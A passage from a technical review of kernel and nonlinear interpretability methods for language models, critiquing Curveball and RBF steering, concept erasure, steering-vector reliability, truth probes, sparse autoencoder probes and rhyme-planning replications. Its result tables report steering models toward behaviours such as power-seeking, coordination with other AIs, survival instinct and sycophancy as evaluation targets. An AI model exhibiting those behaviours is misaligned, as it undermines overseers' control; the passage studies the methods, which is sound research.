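| Rudeness (score) | 26.1 | 85.7 | 100 | 61 |
| Sadness (score) | 19.5 | 15.4 | 100 | 85 |

Curveball did better than the linear vector in seven of the eight behaviour comparisons but only three of the eight trait comparisons. On Llama, the linear vector raised trait scores by 49 points on average and Curveball by 28. The trait sets were about as large as the behaviour sets or larger, so sample size does not explain the difference. Free text may be harder for Curveball because it must find a new pre-image for every token, whereas a multiple-choice answer depends on a single token.

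Seven of the eight trait gains on Phi are multiples of five. Averages over many answers would rarely be this round, so the figures may come from very few answers or from a judge that uses only a few scores.

Each behaviour figure is the maximum over the steering strengths tried, which favours a method whose results vary more between strengths. The two methods also measure strength in different units. A strength of 1 is a step of length 1 in activation space for the linear vector, but in kernel PCA coordinates for Curveball, where the resulting movement in activation space depends on the kernel. The linear vector barely changed any of the four behaviours on Phi, yet it raised trait scores on the same model by 61 to 90 points, so the range of strengths may have been too narrow for the multiple-choice questions. Comparing the methods at equal distances moved in activation space would be fairer.

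Steering can also raise the score on the probability measure by damaging the model. A model that gives each letter a probability of one half, whatever the question, scores 50 per cent. If Llama almost never chose the power-seeking answer without steering, this kind of damage alone could produce a gain close to 47 points.

It could not produce the 93.4-point gain for corrigibility on Phi. A gain this large means that the unsteered model chose the corrigible answer less than 7 per cent of the time. The gain is Curveball's strongest behaviour result, but it doesn't separate the effect of the curve from the effect of using only 20 components.

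### The curvature ratio

Raval and colleagues attribute Curveball's advantage to curvature in the activations. Their main evidence is the ratio of distances discussed earlier, but under the definitions in their appendix, that ratio can exceed 1 because of scale alone.

Let f be the decoder that turns the compressed, or latent, coordinates z back into an activation, and let J(z) be the matrix of its derivatives. The length of a path z(t) through latent space is

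L = ∫ √(z′(t)ᵀ J(z(t))ᵀ J(z(t)) z′(t)) dt

The ratio is the shortest such length, measured in activation space, divided by the latent distance ‖z₁ − z₂‖, so its numerator and denominator are in different units.

If a linear decoder triples all lengths, JᵀJ is 9 times the identity matrix and the ratio is 3 for every pair of points, even though nothing is curved. If it instead doubles lengths along one latent axis and multiplies them by six along another, the ratio ranges from 2 to 6, depending on the direction from one point to the other. A wide spread of ratios or a difference between concepts is therefore not evidence of curvature by itself.

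Dividing by the straight-line distance between the decoded points, ‖f(z₁) − f(z₂)‖, would correct the units. Any linear decoder that keeps points distinct would then give a ratio of 1. On a sphere, the corrected ratio is 1.11 for points a quarter-turn apart and π/2, or 1.57, for opposite points. In Raval and colleagues' sphere simulation, the uncorrected ratio did rise with curvature. But a high value on language-model activations doesn't show how much is due to curvature and how much to scale.

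Averaging over several autoencoders adds another difficulty because, according to the appendix, they are trained independently from different random starting points. The same latent coordinates can correspond to different activations in different networks, so averaging JᵀJ at one set of coordinates may combine measurements from unrelated points in activation space.

Raval and colleagues also present direct evidence that one vector doesn't suit all activations. They grouped the negative examples for corrigibility into clusters and found that each cluster had a different steering vector. Noise can produce this result too. Suppose every pair has the same true difference, but each half of the pair has independent noise. Clustering the negative examples then partly sorts them by noise. A cluster with unusually high values in some direction will have a difference vector shifted the opposite way,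 even though one vector is correct for all pairs. Repeating the analysis on simulated pairs with a constant difference would show how much variation to expect from noise alone.

They also found that Curveball's steps varied in size and direction from one activation to another. A nonlinear map does this whatever data it was fitted to, so the finding describes the map more than the language model. For each concept on Llama, they also correlated step size with the distance between the two halves of a pair. The correlation was between 0.38 and 0.54 for the three behaviours on which Curveball beat the linear vector, and −0.42 for corrigibility, on which it lost. They propose using this correlation to check whether Curveball suits a concept. But among the traits, the highest correlation, 0.14, was for rudeness, where Curveball lost to the linear vector by almost 60 points. A fair test of the check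 would use new concepts.

### Steering with an RBF score

Abdullaev and colleagues avoid the pre-image problem by moving the activation directly. Their method, Kernelized Activation Steering, scores an activation by its average similarity to target examples b, which show the desired behaviour, minus its average similarity to source examples a:

Π(x) = (1/n_B) Σⱼ k(x, bⱼ) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ k(x, aᵢ)

It then moves x in the direction in which Π rises fastest. With a linear kernel, this direction is the difference-in-means. With an RBF kernel, it is

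(1/σ²) [(1/n_B) Σⱼ k(x, bⱼ)(bⱼ − x) − (1/n_A) Σᵢ k(x, aᵢ)(aᵢ − x)]

Each target example pulls the activation towards itself and each source example pushes it away. Setting σ to the median distance between examples, as described earlier, avoids the need to tune it. The method scales the direction to length 1, multiplies it by a step size η, and normally takes only one step.

The RBF steering step is sometimes almost the same as the linear one. If the activations vary equally in thousands of directions, the median bandwidth makes nearly every similarity about 0.61. The terms containing the current activation x then cancel, leaving a multiple of the difference-in-means, and scaling the step to length 1 removes the multiple. The two steps can therefore differ much only if the similarities vary, for example because a few directions dominate. Measuring the angle between the steps on real activations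 would show how much they differ.

A single step also follows a straight line, though its direction depends on the starting point. Abdullaev and colleagues prove that a sufficiently short step always increases Π. For activations with equal variance in every direction, their bound guarantees this only for steps up to about a fifth of the distance between the class averages. In their multiple-choice tests, the linear vector usually worked best at 2.5 times the full distance between those averages. They acknowledge that the bound can be conservative, but if the RBF steps were similarly long, the proof doesn't cover them.

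A degree-2 kernel, (x·y + c)², shows how the choice of kernel can change the direction. Abdullaev and colleagues derive the gradient of its score as

2(M_B − M_A)x + 2c(μ_B − μ_A)

where μ_A and μ_B are the averages of the two groups, and M_A and M_B are the averages of aaᵀ and bbᵀ. The second term is the difference-in-means, and the first responds to differences in how the groups spread.

Suppose each group has 128 examples with 2,048 independent entries of variance 1. The groups have the same true spread, and their true averages lie 8 units apart on opposite sides of the origin. M_B − M_A is then just noise, but multiplying it by a new activation typically gives a vector of length 256. With c = 1, this vector is 32 times as long as the true difference between the averages, so the step goes in an almost random direction. With c = 2,048, the true difference multiplied by c is 64 times as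 long as the noise, and the method is close to linear steering. The choice of c can therefore matter as much as the degree.

### The rerun of Curveball

Abdullaev and colleagues compared their method with linear steering and Curveball on Gemma-2-9B-it. They followed the multiple-choice format of Panickssery and colleagues, whose prompt sets had 290 to 1,000 pairs. For each behaviour, they used 50 validation questions to choose the layer and steering strength, then tested on another 50. The table gives the average percentage probability of the answer matching the behaviour when a system prompt discouraged that behaviour.

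| Behaviour | Unsteered | Linear | Curveball | RBF | RBF, 64 landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 8.7 | 39.5 | 27.5 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| Corrigibility | 0.1 | 33.8 | 35.1 | 43.5 | 51.8 |
| Hallucination | 24.0 | 44.0 | 26.0 | 55.0 | 54.1 |
| Preference for immediate reward | 1.3 | 49.6 | 51.4 | 58.5 | 55.3 |
| Survival instinct | 43.7 | 43.6 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| Sycophancy | 53.2 | 53.5 | 53.6 | 53.7 | 53.2 |

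Curveball beat the linear vector by less than 2 points on corrigibility and immediate reward, but lost by 12 points on coordination and 18 on hallucination. The exact RBF method beat both other methods on these four behaviours, though it led the linear vector by only 0.7 points on coordination. None of the methods had much effect on survival instinct or sycophancy. In a separate experiment on refusal, the RBF method matched or beat the linear one, while Curveball had almost no effect at the selected settings.

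Abdullaev and colleagues warn that the comparison may be unfair to Curveball, because they had as few as 256 activations, while the original fits used 1,500 to 2,000. They kept Curveball in the comparison to show how hard nonlinear steering is with little data. The smaller sample is a plausible explanation for Curveball's results, particularly because a cubic inverse has many coefficients, but the model, examples and tuning also changed between the two papers. Refitting Curveball to random subsets of Raval and colleagues' examples, with the same model and settings, would isolate the effect of sample size.

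The linear and RBF methods were also not tuned equally. Both used the same list of 88 strengths at two layers, but they apply the strength differently. The linear method multiplies the unscaled difference-in-means by the strength, and its best value was usually 2.5, where the list rises in steps of 10 per cent. The RBF method uses the strength as an absolute distance, and its best values for the four behaviours were between 275 and 435. Much of the list between 350 and 450 rises in steps of about 1 per cent. The RBF method therefore had more chances to find a good strength in its useful range, although this alone is unlikely to explain its 11-point lead on hallucination.

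A more serious doubt is whether the gains show that steering promoted the intended behaviour. Abdullaev and colleagues repeated the test without a system prompt and with one that encouraged the behaviour. Across the three conditions, exact RBF steering clearly raised the probability in ten cases, from between 0.05 and 44 per cent to between 36 and 60 per cent. In the four cases that started above 60 per cent, it added at most 0.14 points. A long step that destroys the model's preference between A and B, or one that makes it favour one letter regardless of the question, would produce much the same pattern by moving the average towards 50 per cent.

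The pattern isn't conclusive. In the table, no method produced the gain of about 6 points on survival instinct expected of an indifferent model, and immediate reward rose clearly above 50 per cent. Steps of the same length in random directions would be a useful null control. If they also raised the probability from near zero to 40 or 50 per cent, we could learn little about the behaviour from the measured gains.

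### Approximating the kernel

The last column of the table is for the Nyström method, which approximates a kernel from its values at a few landmark points. Abdullaev and colleagues chose 64 examples at random as landmarks. All the examples still influence the weights, but the step combines only pulls and pushes from the landmarks. This restriction can act as regularization.

The approximation raised the probability for corrigibility by 8.4 points and for coordination by 2.0, and lowered it for the other two behaviours that responded. Abdullaev and colleagues chose the strength and layer separately for the approximate version, so these differences may not come from the kernel alone. Still, the exact RBF method scored 8.3 points higher than Curveball on corrigibility, about as much as the approximation added. A better score therefore doesn't imply a more accurate description of the activations,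 since a cruder kernel can improve the score by a similar amount.

*COLD-Steer* (Sharma and Trivedi, 2026) estimates how one training step on a few examples would change the activation for a new prompt. Each example contributes a gradient, the change to its own activation that would alter its loss fastest. A kernel can weight these gradients by the similarity between the new prompt and each example, but the paper sets the kernel to 1, which gives every prompt the same shift. Difference-in-means is a special case of this method with a particular loss.

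Sharma and Trivedi report strong results with the constant kernel. Overall, they found that COLD-Steer matched or beat other methods with 10 to 50 times fewer examples. An RBF kernel approaches 1 everywhere as its bandwidth grows, so the constant kernel is the limiting case, which ignores differences between inputs. With tens of examples, extracting a better signal from each one may help more than letting the shift vary between prompts.

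### Removing a concept from one kernel's view

In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) asked whether any single kernel captures a concept completely. If one did, removing the concept from its feature space would prevent every classifier from detecting it. They studied gender in GloVe, an older set of 300-dimensional word vectors. They labelled 15,000 words as male-biased or female-biased by their position along the direction between "he" and "she", and trained on 7,350 of them.

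They trained an eraser and a classifier against each other. The eraser removed one direction from the kernel's feature space, and the classifier was trained to predict gender from what remained. They then trained a neural network to turn the original word vectors into new ones whose features matched the erased features, another approximate solution to the pre-image problem. New classifiers were then trained to predict gender from these word vectors. Before erasure, every kernel classified gender with more than 99 per cent accuracy. The table shows the percentage accuracy after erasure, where guessing would give about 50.

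| Kernel used for erasure | Same kernel and settings | Polynomial, other settings | RBF, other settings | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Polynomial | 59 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| RBF | 69 | 98 | 96 | 97 |
| Laplace | 75 | 98 | 96 | 97 |

After erasure with a polynomial kernel, a classifier with the same kernel and settings reached 59 per cent accuracy on average, while one with different polynomial settings reached 98 per cent. Combining several kernels did not help, and the neural network always recovered gender. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that no kernel they tried captured the concept completely.

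Converting the features back to word vectors caused part of the problem. In feature space, the eraser brought accuracy in predicting gender close to chance for every kernel. After the conversion, accuracy averaged 69 per cent for the RBF kernel and 75 per cent for the Laplace kernel. The neural network that did the conversion may have left traces of gender, and the approximate kernel used for erasure may also have contributed.

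Even a perfect pre-image would not have solved the whole problem, because two groups with the same average in a kernel's feature space can still be separated by another nonlinear rule. Suppose an activation is a single number. In one group it is −1 or 1 with equal probability. In the other it is 0 half the time, and −√2 or √2 a quarter of the time each. Both groups have an average of 0 and an average square of 1, so their averages in the feature space of a degree-2 kernel are identical, leaving no difference to remove. Yet the degree-4 rule (x² − 1)² separates the groups perfectly, giving 0 for every activation in the first and 1 for every activation in the second.

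The nonlinear kernels also had no clear advantage on a practical measure of bias, which compares how strongly male and female names are associated with words for science and art. Erasure reduced the effect from 1.56 to between 0.71 and 0.75 with every kernel, including the linear one. Other information mostly survived, and when Ravfogel and colleagues applied RBF erasure to BERT's representations of short biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 76.9 to 74.2 per cent.

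### Later erasure methods

Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain the failure in similar terms. Linear erasure in a kernel's feature space protects only against classifiers that are linear in that space. Their method instead trains a series of encoders to make the new representation statistically independent of the concept. They measure dependence with the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion:

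HSIC = (1/n²) trace(KHLH)

K is the Gram matrix of the representations, L is the Gram matrix of the concept labels, and H centres them. With suitable kernels, including the RBF kernel, the true value is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent, in which case no classifier could recover the concept from the representation.

In tests on BERT, the best earlier method left the concept 8 to 14 percentage points more predictable than chance, depending on the dataset and on whether BERT had been trained further. After Akbari and colleagues applied their method, the strongest classifier they tested predicted the concept with about chance accuracy. They also tested Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where erasing gender reduced accuracy on the main task less than it did with BERT.

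HSIC estimates from a few hundred prompts are less reliable than the theory suggests. The estimate is positive even for independent data, partly because the diagonal of the kernel matrix K compares each point with itself. An encoder can also lower the estimate by fitting the training sample, without making new activations independent of the concept. Akbari and colleagues found that a skewed sample made their method lose more useful information during erasure.

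A small set can also make erasure look more successful than it is. The classifiers that recovered gender from GloVe were trained on thousands of words. A flexible classifier trained on 300 prompts may fail because it has too little data, as the RBF probes in Hai and Li's comparison often did. A failed recovery is therefore weak evidence that the concept is gone, unless the same classifier, trained on the same number of prompts, can detect a comparably faint trace of the concept that researchers have left in place.

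*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes the general problem as still largely open and notes that some earlier methods learn invertible functions. An exactly invertible function can make a concept harder for a particular classifier to find, but it cannot remove the information, because applying its inverse restores the original activation.

*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) uses an autoencoder to address the lack of guarantees and gives two conditions that together ensure complete nonlinear erasure. It also reports a better balance between erasure and usefulness than earlier methods across several datasets and language models. The conditions apply to the whole population of activations, so meeting them on 300 training prompts would not guarantee that the concept is erased from the activations for a new prompt.

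## What happened when interpretability findings were tested again

The meaning of a failed repeat study depends on what the researchers changed. If a result disappears on a fresh sample of the same kind of prompt, the original rule probably overfitted. If it disappears only when the wording changes, the rule may have relied on a confound. If a stronger baseline does equally well, the original numbers can be right even though the explanation is wrong. If the result fails on another model, that may only mean that the models differ.

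### Steering vectors from a fresh sample

Braun tested how much a steering vector depends on the prompts used to compute it. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed a reference vector from 500 prompt pairs by difference-in-means, then new vectors from random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs. The cosine similarity between a new vector and the reference is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. For most behaviours, the similarity was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. These figures are slightly too high, because the subsets came from the same 500 pairs as the reference.

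Steering vectors were much less stable when computed from small samples. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) wanted to compare vectors from seven prompt formats. With 5 to 30 examples, vectors from the same format varied so much that the differences between formats were undetectable.

Braun's thesis contains the numbers needed to estimate this variation. A single pair's difference vector is about twice as long as the average vector for the behaviours that are easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If each pair's difference is a shared vector plus independent noise, and is M times as long as the shared vector, then vectors averaged over two separate samples of n pairs have a cosine similarity of about 1/(1 + (M² − 1)/n).

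| Pairs in each sample | Easy to steer (M = 2) | Hard to steer (M = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 30 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 150 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 250 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

Two researchers who each wrote five pairs for a hard behaviour would therefore get vectors with little in common. A curved rule has the same problem and adds more noise. For example, the degree-2 steering step described earlier adds a second noisy estimate to the difference-in-means.

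A vector can be stable without steering well. When Braun added instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, ten pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95 in most behaviours, but the vectors steered no better. Pairs that all contrast similar instructions will have similar differences whatever the questions are, so the vector may largely represent the instructions. This also weakens Braun's explanation that steering fails where the difference vectors point in different directions, because aligning them more closely through the prompt did not make steering more successful. The test may have been somewhat unfair to the new formats, because every test question used the original format.

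The thesis also contains a probable case of a linear method overfitting. For behaviours that were hard to steer, the 500 positive and 500 negative activations overlapped when projected onto the difference-in-means direction. Braun then fitted two linear classifiers to these 1,000 activations, and the overlap almost vanished when the same activations were projected onto the fitted directions. But by Cover's count, the activations would have been separable even with random labels, so the separation is little evidence about the behaviour. Testing on held-out activations would have shown how much of the separation generalised.

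Probes can sometimes work with very few positive examples if negative ones are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam and dishonest answers. With 1 to 10 positive examples, using all 1,750 legitimate emails instead of matching the number of positive examples raised the AUC by 0.045 on average. For dishonesty, using 340 negative examples raised it by 0.055. These averages cover only the five probes with the highest AUC in this range, and the gain nearly vanished with 50 to 150 positive examples. In a transfer test on spam text messages, the gain was only 0.012.

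Tyagi and Heimersheim also had a language model write extra spam examples. Doubling the positive examples this way raised the AUC by 0.026, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 made the probes worse, apparently because the probes began to fit the generating model's style. So synthetic prompts can enlarge a contrastive set without adding much independent information.

### Steering on individual questions and new prompts

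Panickssery and colleagues reported that steering vectors changed the average answer for seven behaviours. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) extended the test to 40 datasets and looked at individual questions. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at seven strengths and measured how quickly each model's preference for the answer matching the behaviour rose with strength. On several datasets, steering reduced that preference for almost half the questions.

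Some of the variation depended on the answer format. For example, the corrigibility vector worked better when B was the answer that matched the behavior, while the self-awareness vector worked better when A was. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters in the training set, but that doesn't make a vector work equally well for both letters.

Braun and colleagues repeated the test on 36 behaviours, with 250 training pairs and 500 test questions for each. Steering again moved about a third of the questions the wrong way, ranging from 3 to 50 per cent depending on the behaviour. A vector with no systematic effect would move about half of them the wrong way, so steering was very reliable for some behaviours and useless for others. The finding held up, but the repeat used the same Llama model and layer and much of the same data. Braun's thesis reports many of the same experiments as the paper,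 so the two count as one repeat study.

Overfitting to a small sample explains little of this unreliability. By the estimates in the table, adding more pairs of the same kind would barely change a vector computed from 250 pairs, yet such vectors still move a third of the questions the wrong way.

Tan and colleagues also added system or user instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, then applied vectors they had extracted without these instructions. Steering was weaker on average, but the behaviours that had been easy to steer mostly stayed easy. The rank correlation of steerability between the original and changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. They judged that the vectors transferred reasonably well overall but failed seriously for several concepts. Later summaries, including Braun's, mostly mention the failures.

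Changing the model gave a similar result. Steering tended to work well on the same behaviours in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 on the original prompts and 0.59 on the changed ones. Success therefore depends heavily on the behaviour or its dataset, perhaps because both models represent the same behaviours clearly, or because some sets of questions are better written than others.

### Many directions can produce one behaviour

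A steering vector that changes behaviour as intended may still not be the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a mathematical reason. Let J be the matrix of derivatives that shows how the output scores respond to small changes in an activation. Adding αv to the activation changes the scores by about αJv. If some vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

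J(v + v₀) = Jv

so v and v + v₀ have the same effect, as does v plus any multiple of v₀. No test of the output could tell which of these vectors the model uses.

The argument is exact only for small steps, and only if such a v₀ exists. It may not, because a language model has far more output scores than activation entries. In practice, the argument therefore depends on whether very different directions have nearly the same effect.

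Venkatesh and Kurapath tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. For each of five traits, such as politeness, they computed v from 50 contrastive pairs and added a random perpendicular direction of length 1. Classifiers then scored the text produced with v and with the sum. Averaged over traits, the scores differed by about 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, which they treat as negligible. But if v is much longer than 1, the sum points in almost the same direction as v, so similar scores would be expected.

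In another test, the difference reached about 0.7 standard deviations for truthfulness and agreeableness. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to the classifiers' greater variance on these traits. That explanation is weak because the measure divides by the standard deviation, so greater variance should make the measured difference smaller.

Their measurements of the output scores also suggest that the perpendicular directions matter. Adding a perpendicular direction as long as v moved the scores 54 to 105 per cent as far as adding v did, whereas a true v₀ would not move them at all.

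Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that this shift was 27 to 53 per cent smaller than the shift from replacing v with a random vector of the same length. But replacing v also removes v's own effect. If removing v and adding the random vector have unrelated effects of equal size, the shift without replacement should be 1/√2, or about 0.71, of the shift with it. For Qwen the ratio was between 0.67 and 0.73, so the perpendicular directions acted like random ones.

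Venkatesh and Kurapath's small sample weakens their estimate of how many directions have no effect on the output. They counted the directions along which activations varied across 200 prompts and treated the rest as inert. Two hundred activations can vary in at most 199 directions around their average, so at least 95 per cent of Llama's 4,096 dimensions would look inert regardless of how the model used them. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they did not check whether directions with little variation also have no effect on the output.

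The experiments therefore support the weaker claim that different vectors can score similarly on a coarse measure of behaviour. Braun and colleagues provide better evidence for this. Vectors from different prompt formats had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the formats performed similarly on average, and success with one format usually predicted success with another across behaviours.

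Successful steering shows that adding a vector changes a model's behaviour, but it doesn't show how the model represents the concept. The model may not store the behaviour along that direction, and there may be more than one such direction. Steering is even weaker evidence of representation for a curve fitted by a kernel method, because many curves can start and end at nearly the same activations and so produce the same behaviour.

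### Truth probes on reworded statements

Azaria and Mitchell (2023) trained small neural networks to distinguish true from false statements using a model's activations, and later studies found that linear probes could do this too. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested both kinds of probe on ten models and four datasets. They altered the statements with typos, stray punctuation, negation, unusual word order or translation into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar each version was by its perplexity, which is high when a model predicts the text poorly.

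On Llama 3.1 8B and a set of simple factual statements, the linear and neural probes both had an AUC of at least 0.96 with the original wording. Performance fell as perplexity rose, with a standardised slope of −0.43 for the linear probe and −0.46 for the neural probe. Asking the model whether each statement was true gave a steeper slope of −0.64. Probe flexibility can't be the main cause of the decline if a linear probe and a method without any probe show it too.

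Haller and colleagues trained new probes on each altered dataset, so they did not test whether a probe transfers to new wording. They conclude that the model's representation of truth becomes less distinct on the altered data. Part of the decline may have simpler causes. A typo can make a name unrecognisable, and unusual word order changes the last word, where the probes read the activation. Translation lowered the AUC sharply without raising perplexity, so unfamiliar wording isn't the only cause.

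Levinstein and Herrmann found that Azaria and Mitchell's neural probes failed on negated versions of their training statements. Haller and colleagues later retrained a neural probe on negated statements, and it worked as well as on the originals. The model's activations still contained the information, so the problem was with the earlier probes, which had learned a rule that did not transfer.

The neural probe may also have overfitted on the largest model. Its performance fell much faster on Llama 3.1 70B than on the smaller Llama models, while asking the model directly became slightly more robust with size. The 70B model's activations have 8,192 entries, twice as many as the 8B model's, so a probe can more easily fit chance patterns in the same number of statements. Comparing linear and neural probes at several sample sizes on the 70B model would test this explanation.

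### Sparse autoencoders against tuned baselines

A sparse autoencoder rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Researchers can often describe individual features in words, such as "mentions of living rooms". Some early studies found that probes on these features worked well. The probes seemed especially promising for small or noisy datasets, where they might use an existing feature for a concept instead of learning the concept from few examples.

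Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared sparse autoencoder probes with five baselines on 113 classification datasets, mainly using Gemma-2-9B. The baselines were logistic regression, regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network, each with ten settings to choose from. For each dataset, they picked the baseline with the best validation score and recorded its test score, then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the choices.

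With up to 1,024 training examples, an autoencoder probe was selected on 14 of the 113 datasets, but average test performance fell slightly. There was no meaningful average gain at any of 20 training sizes between 2 and 1,024, or when the classes were unequal in size. In direct comparisons using mislabeled training data or altered test prompts, an autoencoder probe had no advantage over logistic regression on average.

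This method of comparison also shows what can happen when a researcher adds more kernels to a search. Autoencoder probes were selected on up to 40 datasets in some conditions without improving the average test score. A candidate may win on a small validation set by luck, and each added candidate makes a lucky win more likely. The features were also selected, as each probe used the 16 or 128 that differed most between the two classes, out of between 16,000 and a million. With a few dozen examples, some features will differ by chance.

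Some apparent advantages disappeared when researchers used a better baseline. Autoencoder probes looked strong when they combined information from all the tokens in a text, but their advantage shrank when ordinary probes could do the same. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey, makes this point but warns against explaining every disagreement between studies this way, because the studies also used different classifiers, features and models.

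The negative result has held up in later work. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) tested a new type of autoencoder on the same 113 datasets. The new type clearly beat older autoencoders on another benchmark, but only marginally on these datasets. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used simulated activations with known features and found an F1 score of about 0.88 for the best autoencoder, compared with 0.974 for logistic regression. The regression had known labels and up to two million training activations, so this comparison is weak evidence about small samples. But it shows that noisy labels in language datasets can't fully explain the gap.

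*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a null control similar to the random networks described earlier. Autoencoders with parts left at random values scored within 3 to 8 per cent of fully trained ones when a probe could use five features. A good probing score is therefore weak evidence that training found meaningful features.

### Planning in poetry

The repeat studies so far tested directions and classifiers. A claim about a mechanism is broader because it covers which parts of a model do what, and when. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model had active features for "rabbit" at the line break, before it wrote the next line. The researchers suppressed these features and injected another word's feature, varying the position of the change. The effect had a single peak, at the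 line break. In a separate test on 25 poems, the injected word ended the line 70 per cent of the time.

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) repeated the intervention in seven set-ups with open models of 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. As in the original work, Jacopin used cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and describe the computation across a model's layers as sparse features. Every set-up again gave a curve with a single peak, but the peak was at the last token of the prompt, just before the rhyming word, in six set-ups and one token earlier in the seventh, rather than at the line break.

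The shape of the curve was weak evidence. In three of the set-ups, Jacopin injected random features and found the same peak at the last token in 25 of 30 trials, though it was nearly always much smaller. A change at the last token acts directly on the next word, so almost any feature has its largest effect there. The injected word reached a substantial probability in only two of the seven set-ups (0.48 and 0.85). In four others, its probability never exceeded five in a million.

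Jacopin then changed the activations at the line break and let the models write the whole line. In one set-up with Gemma 2 2B, the injected word opened 703 of 720 lines with the change and none without it. The number of lines ending in the injected word's rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 (p = 0.03), but some of those lines ended with the injected word itself. Without them, the count rose from 17 to 23, which is not significant (p = 0.42).

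Jacopin also ran a test on Gemma that did not require a transcoder. He replaced the activations at the line break, in every layer, with those from a poem that was identical except for its rhyme. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines (0.9 per cent), compared with 4 without the replacement. The test could have detected a rate of 1.4 per cent.

These results don't refute the original finding. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is at least a hundred times larger than these models. The methods also differed, since Lindsey and colleagues traced the causes of a particular completion, while Jacopin searched for features that promote rhyming words. Jacopin reports that Hanna and Ameisen (2026) reproduced rhyme planning in Qwen3 models and found it was stronger in larger ones.

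The reproduction also shows how much results can depend on choices that papers leave out. Lindsey and colleagues did not give the steering strength, and in Jacopin's set-ups the best value ranged from 1 to 25. In one set-up, injecting a different feature increased the gain over the original probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold, but the final probability was only 0.009. Earlier code showed active rhyme features at the last token because it read the activations from the wrong place. When Jacopin corrected the code, the values were exactly zero.

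Jacopin did reproduce a different rhyming result, from Maar and colleagues (2026), who had changed rhyming behaviour with difference-in-means vectors. When Jacopin followed their procedure on Llama 3.2 3B, the share of rhyming lines fell from 60 to 30 per cent, as they had reported. On Gemma 2 2B, however, steering made rhymes more common. The vector was about ten times as long for Gemma as for Llama, so the same multiplier produced a much larger change, but steering still had opposite effects on the two models when Jacopin corrected for this.

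### How far the record counts against flexible methods

Most of these failures provide little evidence about kernels. The steering studies used the simplest linear method, and its problems persisted even when there were enough pairs to give a stable vector. Linear and neural truth probes declined at about the same rate. The autoencoder study mainly shows that weak baselines can make a complicated method look useful. The poetry study changed both the model and the way of finding features.

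There are only a few warnings about flexible methods specifically. Neural truth probes failed on negation and declined unusually fast on the largest model. Only the fast decline suggests overfitting, and no one has tested that explanation directly. The rerun of Curveball steering is the closest repeat study for kernel methods, but the researchers who ran it were proposing a competing method.

Selective publication can distort this record in either direction. Kantamneni and colleagues knew of only two earlier studies that found sparse autoencoders unhelpful in practical tasks. If researchers publish mainly their successes, published gains will be too large. Suppose many groups compare a kernel probe with a linear one, the measured difference in AUC has a standard error of 0.03, and they publish only gains significant at the 5 per cent level in a one-sided test. The average published gain will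 be about 0.06 if the true gain is zero, and about 0.065 if it is 0.02. Readers could barely distinguish the two cases from these averages, and in both, an exact repeat on a fresh sample would usually find a smaller gain.

Repeat studies have the opposite bias if a failure to reproduce a famous result is easier to publish than a success. Researchers may also choose to repeat results that they already doubt. Most of the successful repeats described here appear in papers whose overall message is negative. Examples are the stable ranking of behaviours in Tan and colleagues' study and the rhyming result in Jacopin's. Researchers who only confirm an earlier finding may never write up their work.

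Some repeat attempts fail before they produce any result. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) used an AI system to rerun interpretability projects and found that missing software packages and mismatched array sizes often stopped the code. In one project that did run, the repeat found an overlapping set of model components, but in all three evaluation runs a key correlation was 0.72 instead of the original 0.66. A crash is not evidence about whether the original claim was true, so crashes should be counted separately from failed replications.

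## How to validate a kernel method on a few hundred prompts

A repeat study needs new prompts and often new researchers, so researchers with a single set of 300 prompts usually use cross-validation instead. They divide the prompts into parts, called folds, train a probe on all but one fold, and test it on the fold left out, repeating this for each fold. The score is fair only if the test fold had no influence on the probe. Choosing a bandwidth, penalty or layer by its cross-validation score and then reporting the same score is unfair because the test folds influenced the choice.

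### Choosing settings and measuring performance on the same folds

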